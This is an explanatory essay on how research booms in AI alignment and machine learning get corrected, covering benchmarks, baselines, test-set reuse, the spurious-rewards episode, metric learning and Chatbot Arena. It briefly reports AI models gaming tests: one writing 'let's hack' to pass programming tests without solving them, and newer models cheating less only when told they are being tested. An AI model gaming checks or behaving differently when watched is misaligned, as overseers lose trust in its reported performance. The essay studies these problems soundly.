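# Why research booms in AI alignment may correct themselves more slowly than booms in mainstream machine learning

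## What does it mean for a research boom to correct itself?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. It is a young field closely related to machine learning, which builds such systems by training them on data instead of writing out rules by hand. Both fields go through booms in which many researchers take up one method, publish a growing number of papers about it, and find out months or years later how useful it was. Until then, people keep building on a method that may not be worth the effort.

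Researchers do not share a single definition of alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists largely cannot tell what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. It adds that much research therefore uses a narrower definition in practice, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". As an example of unintended behaviour, it cites a system that wrote "let's hack" and then found solutions that passed its programming tests without solving the problems.

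### Booms, tests and baselines

A boom is a period in which many researchers take up a method faster than evidence for it accumulates. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its answers, is a likely example from alignment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, amid "enormous hype". Nanda, one of its founders, now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, which suggests that researchers joined faster than the evidence justified.

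A field corrects itself when its own research shows that a method works less well, or in fewer cases, than people believed, and researchers then change what they work on. For example, a hundred groups might adopt a training trick, and most of them might stop using it on large models after a comparison shows that it helps only small ones. Neither step is guaranteed. Ioannidis (2012) argued in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* that science does not correct itself by default, and *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* (2021) points out that somebody has to do the correcting.

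To correct a research boom, researchers need something to check their results against. Ground truth is the correct answer, which for a photograph of a handwritten 7 is the digit the writer meant. A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a fixed score, used to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists a benchmark's four components and illustrates them with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The components are a problem (which digit is this?), a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric (the share of digits the model gets right) and a public ranking. The best methods now classify about 99.87% of MNIST digits correctly, so the benchmark no longer separates good methods from better ones.

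The arithmetic behind such a score is short. For a model f and n evaluation items, the measured error is

error(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ the penalty for whatever gap there is between the model's answer and the correct one. The yᵢ are the ground truth, and without them there is no score. Freiesleben and Zezulka also set out when this number is a fair estimate of how the model would do on fresh items. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the items must be independent draws from one population; and there must be enough of them. A held-out test, meaning data or a task that the developers of a method never see, serves the first of these conditions. Even when all the conditions hold, the score covers only that problem and that kind of data. A claim that the model is good at recognising images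 in general needs further argument.

A baseline is a simpler or older method that a new one must beat, given the same tuning and resources. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites work by Kapoor and Narayanan on experiments in which evaluation data had leaked into training. Once researchers correct for such errors, elaborate modern methods frequently fail to beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method much older than deep learning. A carelessly tuned baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage just as much. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training) that seemed to beat the usual one, until another researcher noticed that the usual one had not been properly tuned.

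Many goals in alignment lie in the future or are hard to measure, so researchers use proxy tasks instead, which are measurable tasks that stand in for those goals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of training a model to have a hidden goal and asking researchers who do not know the goal to find it, as practice for understanding models whose goals nobody knows.

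Researchers replicate a study, their own or someone else's, by repeating it to see whether the result holds. When researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments, only 36% of the original findings held up by the conventional statistical standard, according to *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research* (2019). Rerunning code on the same data is a weaker check than collecting new data, because any flaw in the data or the design remains when the code is rerun. For this reason, Gelman (2024) warns in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning* that researchers can work openly and in good faith and still produce results that do not last.

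### What can become of a method

A boom can end with researchers dropping the method, keeping it for a narrower use, or making it standard. Language researchers mostly dropped recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time, after the transformer proved much easier to scale. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team narrowed its use of them because it found them good for finding unexpected things but not good enough to justify the field's investment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, became standard.

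A method can also become standard without being the best one available. AlexNet set off the deep learning boom by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest. Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that the network owed part of its influence to that win, since other designs could have delivered the same jump in performance and might then have attracted the investment instead. A field therefore has to find out both whether a popular method works and how it compares with alternatives that attracted few researchers.

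A burst of work can be worthwhile even if most of it fails. Nobody knows beforehand which variant of a new method will work, so a hundred groups trying a hundred variants may be the fastest way to find the three worth having. A field in which few variants fail might just be avoiding risky ideas. The serious waste is the time researchers spend on a method after they could have known better. Gelman, writing about a project of his own, says that if it is heading for a dead end he would rather learn that sooner than later. A fair test of self-correction is therefore how soon the field learns which of the outcomes applies, rather than how many papers fail. The field also has to reach the right answer, since it could quickly abandon a good method because of one botched experiment.

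### Correction time

Correction time is how long researchers take to change course after the first influential claim about a method. In that time, they have to devise a test that can distinguish a good method from a bad one, run it, and accept the result. Any of these steps can cause a delay by itself.

Devising the test is hard because a sound experiment can still answer the wrong question. Several prominent papers reported that generative models degrade rapidly when they train on the output of earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that those experiments trained each new model only on output from the generation just before it. Other researchers found little or no degradation when they mixed real data back in, which is closer to what developers do. The original results followed from the assumption that no real data would be used, and correction was delayed until researchers devised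 a test with a more realistic assumption.

Running a test takes money and labour. *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research* reports that a project to repeat 50 important cancer biology studies shrank to 18, largely because of expense but also because some original papers left out details of their methods.

Researchers can be slow to accept a correction even after the evidence for it is published. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a study led by Ioannidis, which found that researchers kept citing papers at a similar rate after the findings had failed to replicate, and in most cases ignored the failure. Scientists can also be slow to act on doubts about their own work. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) collects statements from 13 psychology researchers who had lost confidence in one of their published findings. It also reports a wider survey,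 which suggests that such losses of confidence are common and rarely become public.

Machine learning has this problem too, because its main conferences have no official way to attach a correction to a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers. It has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. The researcher who spotted the badly tuned optimizer comparison posted the finding on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because they thought the field would not value one.

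Suppose that in January 2022 a group announces a lie detector for chatbots, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model represents as false. It catches 95% of the lies in a list of simple sentences. By the end of the year there are forty papers on variants, nearly all using the same list. Nobody knows whether any variant would catch a model that lies to get something. In March 2023 a different group finishes designing a better test. It will train several models to conceal a particular fact, so that the testers know exactly when each one is lying, and keep those models away from the detector's developers. The work is finished in June 2023. At the same rate of false alarms, the best detector catches 60% of the lies, while a baseline that uses a second chatbot to read the conversation catches 65%.

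Supporters object that lies trained into a model may differ from lies it starts telling on its own, and researchers keep publishing papers on new variants of the detector. In February 2024 the largest groups stop developing new variants. They keep using the detector, but only as a first filter that takes little compute, for when there are too many conversations for the second chatbot to read.

Devising the test took 14 months, running it took 3 and accepting the result took 8, for a correction time of 25 months. Doubling the computing power might have saved six weeks. If a suitable test had already existed in January 2022, the correction would have taken 14 months less, and many of the forty papers would have gone in a different direction or never been written. The stages are harder to separate in real cases. The supporters' objection might have been correct, in which case the field would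 have had to go back to devising a test. Nobody could have known in June 2023 whether the field was accepting the result or still devising a test.

Parts of this interval can be measured. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (2016) timed corrections in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* and found, discouragingly, that severe mistakes took longer to correct, an average of 468 days after publication compared with 186 for mild ones, with very wide variation around both. These figures measure the time until a correction was printed, but researchers may have changed course well before or long after that. The averages also leave out errors that nobody ever corrected.

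### Four kinds of feedback

Four kinds of feedback could shorten the wait, and they act on different parts of it.

Shared benchmarks save the most time on devising a test. If a good benchmark exists before the method does, the 14 months in the example shrink to almost nothing. Shared benchmarks should also speed acceptance, since people who agreed on the score in advance have less room to dispute it afterwards. Choosing between methods depends on how a benchmark ranks them, not on the exact scores. Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, reports that in image recognition, model rankings have carried over well to other datasets, though the scores themselves have not.

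Outside replication mainly shortens the time it takes to run a test. Donoho describes fields in which a researcher can rerun another laboratory's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, which he attributes to sharing data, sharing code that others can execute, and setting public challenges with a score. The process stalls if any of the three is missing. The Netflix Challenge, a million-dollar contest decided in 2009, had public data and a score but no general sharing of code, so competitors could see who was ahead but could not build on the winning work. Replication helps much less when the original test was the wrong one, because repeating it gives the same uninformative answer.

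Independent groups, such as the one that tested the lie detector, have their own funding, ideas and reputations, and no stake in the method. They may also repeat experiments, but they are especially useful because they devise tests that a method's inventors would not think of or would not want to run, and because they make a bad result easier to accept.

Customers test a method by using products built on it. Gelman, writing about statistical software, observes that when a method has more users, it gets tried on more problems and has more ways to fail. Nobody has to devise these tests, and a company that loses money on a method has a reason to accept that it doesn't work. But customers test only for what they notice and care about.

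The claim is that alignment is weaker than mainstream machine learning on all four, and therefore corrects its booms more slowly. On this view, researchers seldom have correct answers against which to check intended behaviour, outsiders often lack access to the models that matter, few groups are independent of one another, and the market pays for usefulness more readily than for alignment. The claim needs evidence both that these weaknesses are real and that they are worse than those of machine learning as practised, which falls short of machine learning as Donoho describes it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 re-evaluation that questioned claims up to six years old about progress in deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks by trial and error. Hardt warns that evaluators no longer know what data a model saw in training, which can distort comparisons between models, and that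 researchers are running out of ways to test models that outdo their human evaluators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" across general-purpose AI, in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. If mainstream machine learning is losing its ground truth, the two fields may be more alike than they were.

Weaker feedback does not necessarily make correction slower. A small field whose members read each other's work might accept bad news faster than a field in which a single conference, NeurIPS, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Settling the question requires dated cases from both fields, timed from the same starting point to the same kind of ending. The comparison should also account for booms that have not ended, even though they have no correction time yet, because omitting them would make the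 field with more of them look faster to correct itself than it is.

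## How do mainstream machine learning booms get corrected, and when does that fail?

Mainstream machine learning mostly corrects itself when someone outside the original group reruns a new method alongside its rivals and finds that it performs worse than its inventors reported. How soon this happens depends partly on how much work the rerun takes. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, has described the conditions under which a rerun takes almost no work.

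### Donoho's three conditions

The conditions are shared data, shared code that others can run, and public challenges with a score. Donoho's standard for all three is that a researcher can get everything immediately, without asking anyone, and ideally with a single line of code. He contrasts this with an older practice in which researchers released some of their code and data and described the rest in the paper. People who tried to repeat such work kept running into undocumented steps and could never be sure of succeeding. Experienced researchers came to distrust most results from other laboratories.

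Each missing condition causes a different failure. If researchers share data and code but nobody has set a challenge, they have no defined task or score to beat, so outsiders have little reason to rerun the work. Clinical data are often private patient records that only a few credentialed people may see, so a team can publish its algorithm and results, but outsiders cannot check them on the same patients. When competitors keep their code secret, as in the Netflix Challenge, outsiders cannot tell whether the winner had a better method. Donoho points out that some contests are so close that arbitrary tweaks can win by luck.

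These conditions explain fast progress, but not necessarily fast correction. If a hundred groups can build on a good result within days, they can build on a bad one just as quickly. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist who commented on Donoho's essay, compared machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm that works on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores the others. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) quote the remark approvingly in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. Researchers in such a field should notice quickly when a method fails to raise the score, but they may take much longer to notice that the score no longer measures anything meaningful.

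### Why a reused test set should wear out

Researchers use the same test set again and again, often for years, and statistical theory gives them good reason to worry about it. If they choose a model without looking at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading its score can be:

P(|test score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test items and ε is the size of the error. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 10,000 test images, so a single model's score on it is within 1.4 percentage points of the model's true accuracy at least 95% of the time. The bound for many models multiplies the right-hand side by the number of models. Even with a million models, there is a 97% chance that every score is within 3 points of that model's true accuracy.

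The guarantee fails once researchers start learning from the scores. They read the leaderboard, keep what worked and adjust it, so later models depend on the test set even if nobody sees the test questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and somebody submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in by coin toss. About half will score slightly above 50% by luck. If the person then makes one last sheet, answering each question the way most of the lucky sheets did, it will score about 57% on the test but would get only about 50% on new questions.

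Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give general rates for how a test set must grow with the number of models it scores, k. If the models are fixed in advance, the test set needs to grow in proportion to log k. If each model can depend on all the earlier scores, and the organisers want every score to be accurate, it needs to grow in proportion to √k. Going from 10,000 models to a million therefore requires a test set 1.5 times as large in the first case and ten times as large in the second.

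Yet the famous test sets lost much less of their value through reuse than this suggests. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and a gain on the old test went with a somewhat larger gain on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test images, the newer models should have lost much of their lead. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

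Another 2019 study examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Competitors see their scores on one part of the hidden data during the contest, and the organisers choose the winner using a separate part that they use only once. The study compared the two sets of scores and found little evidence of serious overfitting.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had already offered an explanation in 2015. A leaderboard only needs to track the best score so far, not score every submission accurately. Their mechanism, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a model beats the record by a clear margin. Because this rarely happens, competitors learn little about the test set, and the log k rate applies again. Researchers who respond only to convincing improvements behave as if they were using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi also mention other possible explanations,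 including that competing models resemble one another.

The Ladder explanation assumes a single ranking, but benchmarks for language models now often report results on many tasks. Allouah and Duchi (September 2026) show why this matters. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Each is the best model for somebody, depending on how much that person cares about each task, so each would count as a new record and release new information. Allouah and Duchi prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set still needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set needs to grow with √k. Since log k is about 14 for a million submissions, even a benchmark without very many tasks may need a much larger test set.

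They also attacked four real benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria, using a method like the coin-toss answer sheets. A "router" sends each question to one of two existing language models at random. After submitting thousands of routers, the attacker builds a final one by majority vote among those that did well. When the attacker saw results only for routers that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every criterion, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only new records on a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. On one benchmark the two figures were 99% and 1%. Requiring new records to win by a margin, as the Ladder does, reduces these false wins. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, they fell from 56% to 8% of trials under a single score, but only from 93%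 to 67% under multi-criteria feedback.

These figures indicate what could go wrong, not how often it does, because nobody develops models by shuffling questions at random. Still, the reassuring evidence from 2019 comes from contests with a single score and may not apply to how developers compare language models now.

### A fast correction: random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers a question several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. The method suits mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It became very popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. By the end of April, some groups reported that it worked with hardly any supervision. One rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and another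 trained a model on a single question.

Most of these experiments used the same few models, especially Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained that model with progressively worse rewards. They kept the training questions and algorithm the same, trained for 300 steps, and measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The untrained model got 49.4% right.

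| Reward | What the model had to do to earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Match the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Match the most common of 64 earlier answers by the same model | 27.1 |
| One example | Match the known answer, with only one training question | 26.0 |
| Wrong answer | Match an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
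| Format | Put some answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss contains no information about whether an answer is right. So a large gain on this model and benchmark was poor evidence that a new training signal was any good.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight more models. Rewarding wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, mostly stayed flat or got worse under the spurious rewards. The group also reran the majority-vote and single-question methods from April, which worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which were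 written after all the models' training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Part of the explanation is how Qwen2.5-Math solves problems. Before this training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Shao and colleagues produced much of the same effect without training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15 points but lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models they tried.

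It is less obvious how a random reward can push a model in any particular direction. The algorithm they used, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and a positive Aᵢ makes that answer more likely. If a coin toss sets the rewards, Aᵢ averages out to zero. But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of each word. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word with probability 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, whereas a word with probability 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry favours whatever the model was already inclined to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math meant writing code. When they removed clipping, in three different ways, random rewards no longer produced the same steady improvement over 650 training steps, though individual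 runs still went up or down by chance.

*Spurious Rewards* soon needed correcting too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and compared the reported scores for the untrained models with official and standardised figures. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one. Graphcore's short review of *Spurious Rewards* puts the starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3%, not 49.4%. From that starting score, the correct reward gains about 14 points, the random reward gains 6.5, and the format reward loses about 1. These differences are rough, since the two starting scores come from different evaluation settings. They suggest that much of the apparent improvement came from teaching the model to cope with the test format.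 This makes the random-reward result less surprising, but it strengthens the warning about impressive gains on Qwen.

All of this happened fast. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* came out on 27 May 2025, about a month after the papers on majority votes and single questions, and a fuller version followed on 12 June. Chandak and colleagues quote figures slightly different from those in the June version, so they probably worked from an earlier draft.

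Open models and code made quick correction possible. Anyone could download the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, the training questions were public, and Shao and colleagues released their code. Chandak and colleagues did not have to train any models, because they could compare the papers' starting scores with published ones. They also asked authors to release their trained models and the individual answers behind each score.

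The openness of Qwen's models had also contributed to the problem. They were free and good at mathematics, so much of the field ran its experiments on them, and the results reflected the models' peculiarities. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, suspected that the model had been trained on questions nearly identical to the test questions but with different numbers. He wrote in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, on the newsletter Interconnects, that nobody could be sure without seeing the training data, which Alibaba had not released.

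The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still treats the cause of the random-reward effect as unsettled and lists three competing explanations. The first is clipping. The second is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third is that strong models in general can benefit from random rewards. The arguments for it are that clipping is too weak to supply a learning signal and that similar gains appear outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, the effects of random rewards differed greatly depending on whether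 the input contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, even when the "problem" was a string of random tokens.

Researchers learned within weeks that their favourite experiment could not distinguish good rewards from useless ones, but more than a year later they still had not agreed on why. Knowing about the flaw matters more for correction than explaining it, since a researcher can test a new reward on several model families without knowing why Qwen behaves oddly. It is less clear how many researchers now do this. No one abandoned verifiable rewards because of this episode. Correct rewards still worked best, and Lambert pointed out that leading companies were training with far more computing power than academic groups, so their models might be learning things that models in these small experiments could not.

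### A slow correction: metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images end up close together and different ones far apart. Image search and face recognition depend on it. Researchers compete mainly over the loss, the formula that training tries to minimise. A classic example from 2006, the triplet loss, uses an image, a second image of the same kind and a third of a different kind:

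loss = max(0, d(same) − d(different) + m)

Here d is the distance from the first image and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the different image is at least m farther away than the similar one. The contrastive loss, also from 2006, works on pairs and uses fixed distance thresholds.

From about 2016, papers kept reporting large improvements over these two losses, often more than doubling the accuracy of the contrastive loss. The field had shared datasets, including CUB200 (birds), Cars196 (cars) and Stanford Online Products, and everyone split them the same way. In March 2020, *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim) reported that the improvement had been "marginal at best".

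They found that the papers had changed several things besides the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network and claimed huge gains over competitors that had used an older network, GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50's top result was a match for 48.7% of the bird pictures, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Some papers described a simple way of cropping training images, but their published code used a more effective method. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters during training, which the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, this added 2 points on the bird dataset.

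The baselines were also weak. Many of the low scores for the two classic losses seem to go back to a 2016 paper that used only N/2 pairs and N/3 triplets from each batch of N images. For a batch of 32, that is 16 pairs out of a possible 496. The paper also set the margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Later researchers mostly copied the poor results instead of running the old losses themselves.

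Worst of all, in most papers the researchers had no validation set, the separate data normally used for choosing settings. They checked accuracy on the test set at regular intervals during training and reported the best value.

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, plus one of them combined with a special way of choosing training pairs. They gave every method the same network, image processing and batch size. They tuned each one with 50 rounds of automated search, using only the half of the categories reserved for training, and then averaged ten runs on the test half. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest image was in the same category.

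| Dataset | No metric learning | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 51.1 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 | 46.9 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Stanford Online Products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

On the bird dataset, a loss from 2006 did at least as well as every newer method. On the other two datasets, the best newer method beat it by a relative 4% or so, whereas papers had claimed improvements of more than 100%. That is some progress, but hardly enough to justify the number of papers. Musgrave and colleagues also note that many papers had offered theoretical explanations for gains that turned out not to exist.

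The shared datasets did not prevent this because they fixed the images but let researchers choose almost everything else. Each score measured a whole package of network, cropping, settings and loss, but readers credited the loss. The test answers were public, so researchers could use them to choose their settings. The 2019 evidence that rankings hold up when test sets are reused does not resolve this problem, because a ranking of packages can hold up on new images without showing which loss is better.

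The usual measure of accuracy was also too coarse, because it gave full marks if the nearest image was right, even if the next nine were all wrong. Another common measure gave networks with random parameters a score of about 81 out of 100 on Stanford Online Products, because that dataset has so many categories.

The compute required probably contributed to the delay as well. The full protocol takes about 10,000 training runs (50 rounds of search with four runs each, then ten final rounds of four, for 14 methods on three datasets). The inventor of a new loss had little reason to do that many runs to make competing methods look better. But a partial check would have taken far less compute, since anyone could have run the triplet loss with a margin of 0.1. Devising a test accounted for little of the roughly four-year delay, because everybody in machine learning knew how to use a validation set.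 An earlier group compared losses more evenly in 2019, but it concentrated on methods from 2017 or before and did not address tuning on the test set. Code sharing eventually helped expose several of the undisclosed differences, but only after somebody read the code.

### A leaderboard with private tests

In metric learning the organisers of the benchmark had no control over what people did with it. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard for language models, the operators had a good deal. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale gives the probability that model i beats model j as

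P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Because visitors keep asking new questions, nobody can memorise the test, which should make the Arena harder to wear out than ImageNet.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models and found a different weakness. Some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 models between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories tested none. Each score depends partly on who happens to vote and what they ask, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high, even if the versions are equally good.

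The operators, who now call the site Arena, replied publicly that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. They also disputed the size of the effect. From simulations, Singh and colleagues had reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen themselves. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of the votes, which is enough to reorder closely matched models but not to make a weak one look strong.

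Singh and colleagues had also tried this in practice by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The point about new votes is a better reply, because votes cast after a model's release will gradually remove the luck from its score.

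New votes cannot help if a company uses private tests to find the version of its model that Arena's visitors like best. Arena's operators ran into this problem in April 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters, and they added the public version separately. Singh and colleagues found that access to Arena data could help with such customisation. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results correlate closely with Arena's. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth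 of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to the operators in November 2024 that one of its models was appearing too rarely. Arena sells evaluations to model developers, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. But both sides published enough detail for outsiders to follow the argument, which is more than most companies do with their internal tests.

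Arena has changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, to call the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Companies can still test unreleased models anonymously. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time.

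### What a benchmark needs to correct a field

A benchmark can expose a weak method only if the method is the main thing that differs between entries. In metric learning, this would have meant fixing the network and the image processing, and requiring authors to tune the old losses as carefully as their own. Authors have little incentive to do that, so organisers or independent groups with a budget for it are better suited to the work. For training methods, the comparison should also include several families of models. The Qwen experiments tested every reward on the same MATH-500 questions with the same marking scheme, but the results were still misleading until someone tried the rewards on Llama and OLMo.

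Developers also need a final test that they cannot practise on. Kaggle's organisers keep one in reserve and use it once, and the 2025 AIME happened to serve the same purpose because it was newer than the models. It also helps to know how many attempts came before a published score, because one result reported out of 27 tells readers much less than a company's only result. A leaderboard that shows just the winners leaves out the number of attempts.

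Even a well-run benchmark can lead a field in the wrong direction. Lotfi and colleagues recall that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines, a rival approach, did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and many researchers switched, reasonably given the evidence they had. Neural networks overtook support vector machines once there was more data and faster hardware, but few people had worked on neural networks in the intervening years. A benchmark compares methods in their current form with current resources, so a poor result shows that a method is behind but is much weaker evidence that researchers should give up on it.

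These corrections work only if somebody knows the right answer or can at least recognise it. The kind of bird in a photograph doesn't depend on whether anyone is running a contest. Lotfi and colleagues argue that questions about whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe are different, because people first have to decide what would count as success. They add that better benchmark scores went with real progress in image recognition, but nobody has yet established that they do so for these questions.

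## Why is it hard to tell whether an alignment method works?

The reality check in metric learning took thousands of training runs, but researchers already agreed on which pictures showed the same kind of bird. To check an alignment method as thoroughly, they need access to the models they are worried about, enough trials to catch the failures, and agreement on how a model should behave. They also need the model to behave the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Researchers have all of these for some alignment problems and almost none for others.

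### Models that do not exist yet

Much alignment research is about systems more capable than any that exist. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that its ultimate goal is usually to work with future models, which will be qualitatively different from today's, so it can rarely directly study what it cares about. Instead, it studies current models and hopes the results carry over. Where current models are very poor substitutes, the team thinks it is usually best to wait for better ones. Waiting makes it take longer to devise a test, and other researchers may build on the method in the meantime.

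Findings about current models can also go out of date very quickly, because a result that is correct for every model in a study may not hold for the next one. In November 2026 a researcher who posts as peralice reported that models often keep cheating in tests even when it is obvious that they are being tested. Four days later this was no longer true of the newest model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a programming task saying that it was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

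Mainstream machine learning has this problem too, since a training trick that works on small models may fail on large ones. But a company usually finds that out when it trains the large model, and the main loss is computing power. If an alignment method fails on a far more capable system, the failure could do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

### Rare and hidden failures

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each conversation. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so 100 conversations without misbehaviour rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million such conversations, all representative of real use. With a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that holds a hundred million conversations a day would misbehave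 about a hundred times a day.

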